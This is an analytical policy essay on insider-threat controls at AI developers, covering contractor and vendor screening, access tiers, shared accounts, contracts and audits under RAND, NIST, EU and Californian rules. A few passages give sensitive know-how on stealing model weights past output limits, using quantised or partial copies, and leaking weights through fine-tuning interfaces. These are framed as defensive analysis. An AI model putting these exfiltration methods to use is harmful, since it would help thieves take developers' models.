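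The phrase "might reasonably obtain" is usefully broad because it covers a contractor who has no access to the weights today but could get it through a routine request or a change of project. But the requirement is limited to parameters, which makes it much narrower. The vendor workers who used Mythos Preview without permission apparently couldn't reach its weights, so the code would not have required a check on them. For workers who write training data, the code relies on its term on tampering, under which the developer inspects the data and need not know who wrote it. Inspection may well be a better safeguard than a background check, since a clean criminal record is weak evidence that someone won't add bad examples to a data set.

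The code is less clear about a cloud provider's technicians, who might reasonably obtain access to the weights because they handle the machines that store them. These technicians work for a supplier, and the code doesn't specify whether "contractors" includes a supplier's employees. A separate term restricts entry to data centres to "required personnel only", with regular inspections for people who shouldn't be there.

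The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must take the security risks of this access into account, and an independent evaluator must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". The code doesn't require background checks on the evaluator's staff unless they count as contractors with access to the parameters.

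Signatories also may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the independence of the tests, because a developer that could read the questions could train its model to pass them. But it also deprives the developer of records it would use to detect misuse by someone at the evaluator. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a page on the company's voluntary commitments, describes a similar practice in which outside evaluators use its models through an interface that, for those who are eligible, keeps no record of the content. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could keep its own logs and agree in advance to hand over the relevant part after an incident.

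### NIST's controls and American law

The clearest rules on outside workers predate the current AI industry. They are in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that federal agencies must use and companies may adopt. Its control on insider threats, PM-12, calls for a programme with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. Under PS-7, the control on external personnel, the organisation sets and documents security requirements for the people its providers supply, requires the providers to follow its personnel policies, and monitors whether they comply. Each provider must also report, within a time the organisation sets, when a worker with a badge, credentials or system privileges leaves or moves to other work.

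PS-7's duty to report departures directly addresses the problem of agency workers' accounts staying open after the job ends. NIST's explanatory note includes firms that provide testing or assessment among external providers, so PS-7 also suits an AI developer's outside evaluators. PS-7 doesn't specify what a background check must contain, and a developer with weak rules for its own staff could pass them on to its vendors. Even so, it is a better starting point for contractors than RAND's SL3. RAND includes PS-7 indirectly at SL4 by requiring the controls of FedRAMP High, a federal standard for cloud services that draws on NIST's catalogue.

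The US rule for companies cleared to hold government secrets covers only workers with a security clearance, so it applies to few of the people who work for or with an AI developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That wording covers everyone, including contractors, but the law doesn't require background checks, an insider-threat programme or any particular terms for contractors. Its protection for people who report serious dangers covers certain employees but not contractors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on a published framework and leaves the choice of personnel measures to the developer.

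A developer must follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, so the state can enforce any promise in it to screen contractors. A promise of only "appropriate access controls" gives the state much less to enforce. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* identifies the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as the company's SB 53 framework.

Two example workers illustrate the practical differences. One is an engineer whom a staffing agency has placed at an AI developer to maintain its training code, and who has access to the weights of an unreleased model. The other is a freelancer who rates the model's answers for a data vendor.

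| Text | Agency engineer | Freelance rater |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 | No clear duty to screen; the agency needs security that matches the developer's | No clear duty to screen; the vendor needs matching security if the work exposes sensitive material |
| EU code, Appendix 4.4 | Background check | No background check; the developer checks the training data for tampering |
| NIST's PS-7 | The agency follows the developer's personnel rules and reports the engineer's departure | The vendor follows the same rules, and reports departures if the rater has an account |
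| US rule for cleared companies | Applies only if the engineer has a clearance | Does not apply |
| SB 53 | The developer describes how it protects the weights from everyone | No term on personnel |

The safeguards covering the freelance rater are weaker in nearly every row, because most of these texts are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which raters can't access. The Mythos affair suggests that this focus is too narrow, since the vendor workers involved didn't need the weights to misuse the model.

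### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them the next year. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights by running an insider-threat detection programme and limiting access to people whose jobs require it. It referred to "relevant personnel" without specifying who employed them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company one point or none for each, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole group discussed the rest. Three indicators concerned the security of model weights: cybersecurity practices, an insider-threat detection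 programme, and limits on who could access the weights.

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. OpenAI had the highest total score in the study but got no point for insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft earned their points by describing a secure research environment and a system for controlling access.

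The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The lower figure matches the companies' scores. Three companies had two points each, and Amazon and Google, the only others above zero, must have had one each. The total is 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17 percent.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have had a good programme without disclosing it. Most of the commitments, including this one, did not oblige companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to tell potential thieves how their monitoring works. Meta's zero is also less damning than it looks, because Meta published the weights of its flagship model at the time, so nobody needed to steal them. The point Anthropic scored shows only that the company had mentioned a programme, not how well the programme worked or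 whether it included contractors.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to other developers, was one of the companies with no points. Wang and colleagues remark that the commitment on weights suited some signatories badly because they largely don't develop models. A data vendor's clients would have gained more from a promise about how the vendor vets and supervises its own workers, but the White House did not ask for one.

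### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic has been unusually open about the limits of its protection. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* says that ASL-3, the stronger level of safeguards it applies to its more capable models, is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. The report says the standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

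The term "sophisticated" is misleading because the report defines it by access, not skill. It covers any insider who has standing access to the systems that handle model weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. Even a skilled hacker who rates answers for a data vendor does not count without such access. The insiders ASL-3 aims to stop are therefore those furthest from the weights, including nearly all vendor workers.

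Despite the exclusion, Anthropic does have controls over people closer to the weights. A second employee must approve each request for access, only company-managed devices can connect, and limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy files of several terabytes. Anthropic's position is that it can't promise these controls would stop someone who already has legitimate access.

The definition doesn't distinguish between employees and contractors, so a contractor who can request access falls into the excluded group, as employees do. It also leaves unclear how to classify the people who run a cloud provider's data centres. If they count as insiders because they have access to systems that process weights, ASL-3 does not cover theft by them. If Anthropic regards them as outsiders, an ordinary theft by one of them might count as corporate espionage, which the standard covers. Anthropic should state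 explicitly which group they belong to.

Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in Anthropic's next report, which covers the period to mid-July, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently met the higher bar. On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of how its key workflows and infrastructure would look under "extreme security practices". A prototype doesn't protect the weights the company uses every day, so the exclusion probably still applied then.

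Anthropic recommends more than this to all developers in a section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the policy's third version, Anthropic thinks companies should be able to withstand insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as the goal. Including the chief executive is sensible, since a programme can't stop its most powerful insiders if it exempts them, and it would make an exemption for contractors hard to defend.

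*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, includes the claim that Anthropic quietly dropped an earlier commitment to strong insider protection at ASL-3. Whether or not the original change was quiet, Anthropic has now stated the exclusion in two public reports.

### What developers ask of their vendors

According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic requires suppliers to follow a code of conduct on legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection. A flow-down clause requires them to apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Vendors that store or process Anthropic's data, or host its infrastructure, must also maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications.

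These terms concern the vendor as a firm. Anthropic's published summary doesn't mention background checks on the vendor's workers, although the contracts themselves may require them. For people who apply to work for Anthropic directly, the company has a privacy notice that covers both employees and contractors, including those whom an agency refers. It lists passports and other official documents that Anthropic may use to verify applicants' identity.

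The Risk Report of August 2026 shows how far practice had fallen behind. Roughly 50,000 people had access to models through the human feedback platforms while the bioweapons filters were off, and the vendors had vetted them without Anthropic's involvement. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found many of these vendors could not have screened out even people pursuing the less advanced of the two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat it assesses. Anthropic also thought that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Anthropic had concentrated on people who could steal the model, and its February report described the controls on weights in detail, but it had paid too little attention to people who could use the model.

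Reports about other developers mostly concern their own buildings and staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* investigation that cited a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has installed turnstiles, screened off parts of its offices, and put public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers apply to employees and contractors alike, but they do not restrict a vendor's worker who connects from another country.

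Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors about applicants with false identities and about states or competitors that might pressure people after they join. Both risks apply at least as much to workers recruited by a vendor, whom Anthropic may never interview.

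### The hiring of counterintelligence staff

Developers are spending more on counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking company. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from 9 in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

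The increase began before the autumn scandals, so it isn't just a reaction to the microphone at OpenAI or the suspected Chinese agent close to Nvidia's chief executive. The category is probably broad. Reuters found vacancies for a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills at OpenAI and a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic, a job that usually involves studying outside attackers. The figures also don't show how many of the new staff deal with vendors.

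## How should access be limited for staff, contractors and vendors?

A company should base each person's access on what their work requires rather than on their contract, although there is a reasonable case for separate, stricter rules for contractors.

### The case for separate contractor rules

A company usually knows less about its contractors than about its staff, and it may not hear when they leave. Many contractors also have other clients, some of which may be competitors. A blanket rule such as "no contractor may open the training code" addresses all these concerns. Managers can apply it without judging individuals, and auditors can check it easily.

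A company can address these legitimate worries more accurately by turning each one into a condition of access. For example, it can deny access to the training code to anyone whose identity it hasn't verified, whose background check it hasn't seen, or who works on a personal computer. More contractors than employees will probably fail these conditions, although an employee hired remotely last week may also fail, and a long-serving agency engineer may meet them all.

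A blanket rule for contractors also gives people a reason to work around it. If a contractor needs something the rule forbids, an employee may run the job for them or share a password, and the logs then show the wrong person. If the company later hires that contractor as an employee, the restrictions disappear even though the person hasn't changed. The rule also does nothing about employees who steal, such as Google's Linwei Ding.

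The company shouldn't use contract type to decide what a person can open. It should still record the contract type, because that determines who can vouch for the person and who will report their departure.

### From a list of assets to a closed account

The company starts by listing what it wants to protect and where every copy is, because the later steps would not protect a forgotten copy on a test server. At SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, RAND wants developers to keep model weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't simply make another copy.

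Next, the company lists every account that can reach each asset and names a human owner for it. The list must include door badges, automated services, AI agents and the keys that let programs use a model, since any of these can give access. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects companies to keep this kind of record and frequently remove permissions that people no longer need. If nobody claims an account, the company should suspend it and see whether anyone reports a problem.

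The company then puts each account owner in an access tier according to the most sensitive system their work requires. Someone who needs a more sensitive system for an afternoon can get temporary permission without changing tiers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect know-how, recommends tying such permissions to a specific work request and having the system withdraw them automatically. The system must also check every request against the account's tier, which apparently didn't happen in the Mythos Preview affair.

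Every permission gets an expiry date. Under SL3, nobody has permanent access to sensitive systems, and people must renew their permissions periodically. Expiry is especially useful for contractors because their access ends even if nobody tells the company they have left.

The system should require two people for a few dangerous actions, including copying weights, turning off safety filters, changing training code and moving an account to a more sensitive tier. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights needs several approvals each time, including one from a senior executive such as the head of security. RAND warns that the rule is worthless if people can bypass it, for instance with a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly.

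Two-person approval is also safer when the system picks the approver at random than when the requester chooses. Suppose one employee in 200 would approve a theft in return for money. With random selection, a thief has a 1 in 200 chance of getting a willing approver, and an honest one may report the request. A thief who can choose the approver needs only one friend who will agree. Two-person approval also helps when an outsider has taken over an account, because the outsider then needs a second one. However, people soon stop reading requests that arrive all day, so the list of dangerous actions that need approval has to be short.

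Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same procedure to staff and contractors when their work ends. The company promptly cuts off access to systems and buildings, recovers its equipment, and gets confirmation that the person has returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts. It should also cancel any keys the person created for programs, because these can keep working after the account closes. Apple's allegations about its former engineer involve an unreturned laptop and a software bug, so it is worth testing whether a closed account still allows access.

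### Why shared vendor accounts defeat these steps

Suppose a data vendor has one login for a team of twelve raters, who pass the password on when shifts change. The AI developer can still list its assets, but it will think one person can access them when twelve can. The account has no single owner, and naming the team's supervisor as its owner would only give the developer someone to contact after an incident.

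The shared login also needs enough access for whichever of the twelve raters needs the most, so the other eleven have more than they need. Somebody is always using it, so it never looks abandoned, and the supervisor renews it whenever it is due to expire. If the team has two such logins, one rater can make a request with the first and approve it with the second. When a rater leaves, the developer has to change the password for everyone else or let the former rater keep access.

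RAND prohibits shared accounts at SL1, its lowest security level, which is meant to stop amateurs. A developer that lets its vendors share accounts therefore falls short of SL1, even if it protects its own offices well.

Vendors probably share logins because workers come and go quickly and new accounts take time to arrive. A developer can remove much of the temptation by providing free accounts within minutes. It doesn't need to know every rater's name. Each rater can have a unique number and a separate login, while the vendor keeps the list of names, which the developer can request if something goes wrong.

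### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company with 3,000 staff, 800 contractors and 20,000 vendor workers assigns each person to one of five access tiers.

| Tier | What its members can reach | Staff | Contractors | Vendor workers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One work platform, assigned tasks, released models with filters on | 0 | 0 | 17,500 | Individual login; no other systems; 90-day expiry |
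| Office | Email, general documents, ordinary rooms | 1,400 | 450 | 350 | Individual login or badge; 180-day expiry |
| Preview | Unreleased models with filters on | 900 | 200 | 2,050 | Permission for each model by name; full logging; 60-day expiry |
| Core | Training code, data systems, safety tests, unfiltered models, server rooms | 620 | 140 | 100 | Background check; company-managed device; two-person approval for dangerous actions; 30-day expiry |
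| Weights | The weights themselves, by restricted routes | 80 | 10 | 0 | All Core controls; caps on numbers; limits on outgoing data |

Most vendor workers rate answers or write training examples, so they are in the Task tier. When the vendor asks some of them to test an unreleased model, those people move to Preview until the project ends. The 350 vendor workers in the Office tier are mainly guards, cleaners and caterers. The 100 in Core are 60 outside evaluators, 25 engineers from software suppliers and 15 data-centre technicians.

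A contractor who edits job advertisements has Office access. A contractor who maintains training code has Core access, under the same controls as the employees on that team. The chief executive has Preview access, because a person can approve a copy of the weights without being able to make one.

In this invented example, the Core and Weights tiers together have 950 members, of whom 700 are staff, 150 are contractors and 100 are vendor workers. If the developer applied its strictest rules to everyone without an employment contract, it would burden 20,550 people who can't reach anything in those tiers and miss the 700 employees who can. Unless the numbers were very different, contract type would be a poor guide to who needs the strictest rules.

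The developer trains its models on what people in the Task tier write, so it needs to limit how much they can contribute as well as what they can read. It can cap the share of any data set that comes from one worker or vendor team, so that a person who adds bad examples affects only a small part of it.

Expiry dates matter most in this tier. Suppose 8,000 of these workers leave each year and the vendors fail to report one departure in 20. Without expiry dates, 400 accounts would be open with no rightful user after one year, and 800 after two. With a 90-day expiry, an unreported leaver's account stays open for 45 days on average, so about 50 such accounts are open at any time. This works only if the developer checks each renewal against an up-to-date list of workers, because automatic renewal would keep leavers' accounts open.

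### How many people should reach the weights?

At SL3, RAND limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room where guards check that no storage device enters or leaves. Up to 20 may copy the weights. RAND sets no cap on ordinary use of a model, where a person sends a question and receives an answer.

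Everyone with access counts towards these caps, regardless of employer. Suppose all 90 people in the invented developer's Weights tier have output-limited access, 40 can also use the isolated network and 12 can make copies. These numbers are within all three caps. The 15 data-centre technicians are excluded only because the developer encrypts the drives they handle. Without encryption, they would have direct access too, bringing the total to 55, above the cap of 50. Their access would also break SL3's ban on access by third-party services.

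The output limit is there because model weights are very large files. RAND suggests, for example, that each approved researcher could take out 1 GB of data a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 such accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, they could remove 600 GB in a year, which is more than half of a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model.

A thief doesn't need the whole file, however. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a copy that keeps only 4 of those bits can still perform decently. Many models also consist of specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. With both shortcuts, 1 TB shrinks to about 63 GB. RAND's advice is to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size, so a 1 TB model counts as 100 GB at most. The time a theft would take is then:

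months needed = effective size ÷ (number of accounts × monthly allowance)

One account would need 100 months, or more than eight years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Ten accounts would need ten months, and 50 would need two. Fifty researchers seem unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who takes over the system that issues accounts could control all 50 accounts without anyone's help.

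RAND's example allowance of 1 GB a month per researcher is also too generous by another of its benchmarks, that total output should stay below about 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that limit is 10 GB a year for everyone combined, but a single researcher could take 12 GB a year. All 50 researchers could have the full allowance only if the model took up at least 60 TB. Both the allowance and the 1 percent limit are illustrations, so a developer should first decide how much data may leave in total and then divide that among the people who need it.

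Contractors' accounts have to count toward the same total as employees' accounts. Suppose the research department gives the allowance to 50 employees and another department, with its own list, gives it to 30 contractors. Together, the 80 accounts could remove the 100 GB in about five and a half weeks, even though each list looks reasonable on its own. A contractor who gets a new account for a second project while the old one is still open has a double allowance. If four contractors share an account, the allowance doesn't grow, but three people have access to the weights without appearing in the records. The developer therefore has to count both accounts and people.

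The specialists whom RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

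Part of this disagreement goes away if people can do their work without being able to read the weights. RAND describes an interface for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. The researcher sends in data, receives the results from the model's last layer and sends back corrections, but never sees the weights. A badly designed interface could still leak them. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time would let a researcher collect them all by running it repeatedly. Letting researchers write their own formula for scoring the model's errors is also risky, because the formula could return a weight as the score.

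A developer could probably give 100 people access through good interfaces more safely than it could let 20 people read the weight files freely. However, this makes some research harder, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. If the developer has to reduce the number of people with access, it should remove those who need it least, even if contractors would be easier to remove, because some contractors may be doing the work that most requires access.

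### Why know-how is harder to confine

Output limits don't protect know-how, because know-how takes up so little space. A limit of 1 GB a month still allows roughly 300,000 pages of plain text, and a valuable training method may fit on one page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the attention mechanism behind today's language models, one of the field's most important ideas, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

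Know-how also has to be shared to be useful. A training method exists in code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and in the memories of the people who use it. The more employees or contractors work with it, the more likely it is to leak, and some may not realise that what they know is secret. Cleaners and visitors can read notes about it on a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

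An AI coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may also reveal part of a secret method to a contractor whose own account can't open the file. The simplest remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. This doesn't work if the company has trained the assistant on its secret code, because the model may reproduce that code for anyone who uses it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as their main defence, dividing know-how into compartments so that few people know all of it. They illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under a basic need-to-know rule, the other team's leader instead sends a summary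 of how the data affects the results. Chen can do the job just as well, and a thief who breaks into Chen's account doesn't get the recipe.

Stricter levels add ways to enforce the same idea. At the level meant to defend against insiders and organised criminals, each compartment has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the system logs whatever passes between compartments. The level meant to defend against foreign intelligence agencies adds separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people must approve Chen's request. At the highest level, the teams work in separate secure buildings, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

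Compartments discourage researchers from combining ideas from different teams, which is often how they make progress. The specialists disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth it. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, so they disagreed mainly about how much a particular secret is worth. Only one of the 20 specialists took part as an expert in AI research, so the study is probably a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much the restrictions would hinder researchers.

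Compartments suit contractors particularly well because their work often has a narrow purpose. The invented developer could assign each of the 150 contractors in its Core and Weights tiers to a single compartment and give them summaries of anything else they need. A contractor who later works for a competitor would then know only one part of the method. If rivals are likely to discover a technique within a few weeks, though, keeping it from colleagues may harm the company more than a leak would.

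## How can a company vet and bind people it does not employ?

Before a company assigns someone an access tier, it has to decide whether to let that person in. It interviews its own applicants, orders their background checks and reads the results. It usually does none of this for a vendor's workers, and relies on a contract that requires the vendor to do it properly.

### One worker from selection to departure

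Suppose a data vendor recruits a freelance chemist who lives abroad and works from home to write and rate answers for an AI developer. The vendor and the developer would typically share the job of supervising the chemist roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The vendor's recruiter | The vendor | The vendor |
| Screening | A screening firm that the vendor pays | The vendor; the developer may get only a "pass" | The vendor; the developer only if the contract lets it refuse people |
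| Daily work | The vendor checks quality; the developer logs the account | Each sees its own half | The vendor can question the chemist; the developer can close the account |
| Move to a more sensitive project | The vendor's project manager | Often only the vendor | The developer, if the move needs its approval |
| Departure | The vendor | The vendor first, and the developer once someone tells it | The developer closes the account; the vendor recovers any equipment |

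The vendor knows more about the chemist than the developer does, but it has a reason to be lenient because it earns nothing until the chemist starts work. The developer has more to lose if the vetting misses something.

In *Contract Staff*, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) holds the organisation that grants access responsible for the risk, whatever the agency supplying the contractor has promised. NPSA advises that organisation to use the same personnel security measures for contractors as for its own staff. If business pressure forces it to accept less, it should assess the risk and decide what to do instead. The UK Government's *HMG Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2018) likewise sets a single screening standard for civil servants, the armed forces, temporary staff and government contractors.

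At an AI developer, "the same measures" should mean the same checks for everyone in the same access tier. The chemist therefore needs fewer checks than an agency engineer who works with the model weights.

### What a background check can find

NPSA's *Employment Screening* lists the usual parts of a check: identity, the right to work, employment history, qualifications, criminal records, finances and time spent overseas. Ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with experts.

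A background check can expose an invented doctorate or a job the chemist left out because it was with a competitor. It can find a conviction if the screening firm searches the right country's records. It won't find an offence nobody prosecuted or a plan the chemist has kept secret. The results describe the owner of the identity papers, who may not be the person doing the work.

The evidence that background checks predict insider harm is thin, partly because the question is hard to study. Employers turn away many applicants who fail, so nobody learns what those applicants would have done. Known cases are few, and companies often keep them quiet. Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Robert Hanssen all held security clearances, which require far more thorough investigations than a data vendor carries out. Their cases prove that vetting misses people, but not that it is useless, because only cleared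 people had access to those secrets and nobody knows how many would-be spies the process rejected or deterred.

A background check can find only what is already in a person's past. If 20 of a vendor's workers will eventually do deliberate harm, and four of them have something in their past that a check could find, even a perfect check stops only those four. Some of the other 16 will run into debt or be bribed by criminals after they start work. The criminals who attacked Coinbase, for example, paid people who already worked in customer support.

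Repeated checks can reveal changes such as new debts, a recent conviction or a second job. Linwei Ding founded a company in China while working for Google. A yearly question about outside interests might have exposed this, or at least required Ding to lie in writing. Gekker and colleagues want companies to repeat checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Contractors can easily escape these checks. NPSA warns that a company may renew a contract for years with little or no re-screening.

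An annual check would miss many vendor workers because they leave before the year is up. It is better to check again when a contract comes up for renewal or when the worker moves to a more sensitive tier. If the chemist is about to start testing an unreleased model, the developer can withhold access until the result arrives.

### Clearances and personality tests

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the US government's vetting for classified work to employees and contractors in sensitive jobs at AI companies. A clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants complete long government forms, give fingerprints, may have to take a polygraph test and can face legal penalties for some lies. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers, or it could carry out only parts of the investigation,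 such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance.

The best argument for the proposal is that a government may know about such links when no commercial screening firm could. But the paper supports the proposal with examples, including Ding and North Korean impostors, and doesn't compare vetted workers with unvetted ones. The experts consulted for the paper ranked enhanced checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important priorities.

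The proposal also has serious drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict vetting can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. US clearances are generally open only to citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers and most data workers abroad. Questions about mental health treatment may discourage people from seeking it. And a government that can refuse a clearance can influence whom a private company employs, which is a lot of power to grant on the present evidence.

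The limited version seems worth trying for anyone who can reach the weights or the training code, whoever employs them, as long as people it rejects can appeal. At the invented company in the previous section, this would mean vetting 950 people, including 250 who are not staff. Extending it to all 20,000 vendor workers would cost a great deal and add little protection. The exception is people who test models with the weapons filters off, who never touch the weights but could do harm with the models' answers. Anthropic found that many of its vendors' checks were too weak for this risk.

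The case for personality screening is weaker. Psychologists have linked deliberate insider offences to "dark" traits such as narcissism, deceitfulness and a desire for control, but applicants can hide these traits. The link is also based on known offenders, who may differ from those who were never caught. Harmful insiders are so rare that most people who scored badly would be harmless, and the test would do nothing about careless workers or stolen accounts.

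A manager who knows a worker well is more likely to notice debt, illness or a grievance, and can offer help. Freelancers often have no such manager. NPSA warns that the firm supplying a contractor may not feel responsible for that person's welfare. A developer could require its vendors to give each worker a named person to turn to.

### What the contract should require

NPSA's *Supply Chain Security Considerations*, a checklist for writing contracts with suppliers, covers security standards, notices, reviews and termination. Its questions are about the supplier as a firm, and none covers naming individual workers, reporting their departures or removing them, so a developer has to add those terms itself.

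The contract should first set the screening standard by listing the required checks, how recent they must be, and which results bar a person from which tier. If it asks only for "appropriate" screening, the vendor decides what that means. The developer also needs to inspect a sample of files or get confirmation directly from the screening firm, because otherwise the vendor can simply declare that everyone passed. NPSA suggests setting deadlines for improvement when a supplier falls short, and excluding security from any force majeure clause, which excuses a company from its duties after an extraordinary event.

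A list of named individuals links each account to someone who has passed the checks. That link no longer holds when a short-staffed vendor sends a substitute or a freelancer quietly gives the work to a friend. The developer should compare the list with the accounts in use, whether it identifies people by name or by number.

Flow-down clauses extend these duties to subcontractors. The developer needs them because it normally has no contract with an agency that its vendor hires, so it can't easily enforce anything against that agency. The clauses fail when a vendor copies the wording into its own contracts and never checks whether subcontractors comply. NPSA therefore suggests that suppliers disclose any subcontractor who might gain access, and that the client keep the power to restrict that access. Incident reports can also get lost on the way up to the developer. If three firms stand between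 a worker and the developer, and each passes on four out of five incidents it learns of, the developer learns of only about half.

The contract should set deadlines for reporting incidents and departures. A vendor may delay for fear of losing the client, or because its deadline begins only once it has "confirmed" a breach. A safer contract starts the deadline at the first reasonable suspicion and promises not to penalise a prompt report. NPSA sensibly suggests a right to terminate the contract if the supplier moves work abroad, changes ownership or lets its security become unacceptable, but for breaches it suggests an agreed timetable, a thorough investigation and corrective action.

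Vendors should also report dismissals for misuse of data, even when they consider the matter closed, because several small incidents can be part of one campaign, as they were at Coinbase. These reports need to go to both the multidisciplinary insider-threat team that CISA recommends and the manager who buys the vendor's services.

The right to audit lets the developer check what the vendor has told it. NPSA recommends using it regularly and after any incident or significant change. Many companies probably never use it, or give so much notice that the vendor can fix or hide problems first. Auditors learn little about freelancers who work at home from an office visit, so they should ask for account lists, screening records and the dates on which departed workers lost access.

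If something goes wrong, the vendor has to preserve its records, hand over the relevant ones and arrange interviews. It may want to dismiss the worker immediately, but a dismissed worker has little reason to talk to anyone, so the contract should require the vendor to suspend the person and consult the developer first. A freelancer's own laptop is harder to examine because both companies may lack the right to do so. For sensitive work, the developer can avoid this problem by supplying the computer.

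Finally, the developer should be able to have a person removed from its work at once, without first proving misconduct. A removed worker may come back through another vendor, so the developer needs its own record of removals and a way to check new recruits against it. Someone should review that record, because a mistaken entry could make an innocent person lose a series of jobs.

### What a security certificate proves

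Companies often ask a prospective vendor for a SOC 2 report before sharing anything with it. In this report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Vendors may also hold a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

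A genuine Type 2 report is evidence that an outsider tested certain controls in a system whose boundaries the vendor described. Those boundaries may include the vendor's office staff but exclude thousands of freelancers. The auditor may confirm that personnel files contain background checks without judging whether the checks were any good. Sampling can also miss workers who were never screened. If a vendor has 5,000 workers and never screened 100 of them, an auditor who picks 25 files at random has about a 60 percent chance of picking none of the 100.

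A British scheme for defence and government suppliers is closer to what an insider-threat programme needs. It accredits a supplier's personnel security itself, according to the UK Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance* (2021). The assessment covers the supplier's insider-threat risk assessment, its screening before formal vetting, and its "aftercare" (continued attention to people who have passed). AI developers could ask for something similar from the vendors whose workers have the most access.

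In the spring of 2026, a dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing security audits, raised the question of whether some certificates are genuine. In *Delve*, an anonymous critic called DeepDelver accused the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that "rubber stamp reports". DeepDelver also alleged that Delve's supposedly American auditors were Indian certification firms operating through US shell companies. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that DeepDelver is a former Delve client and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory.

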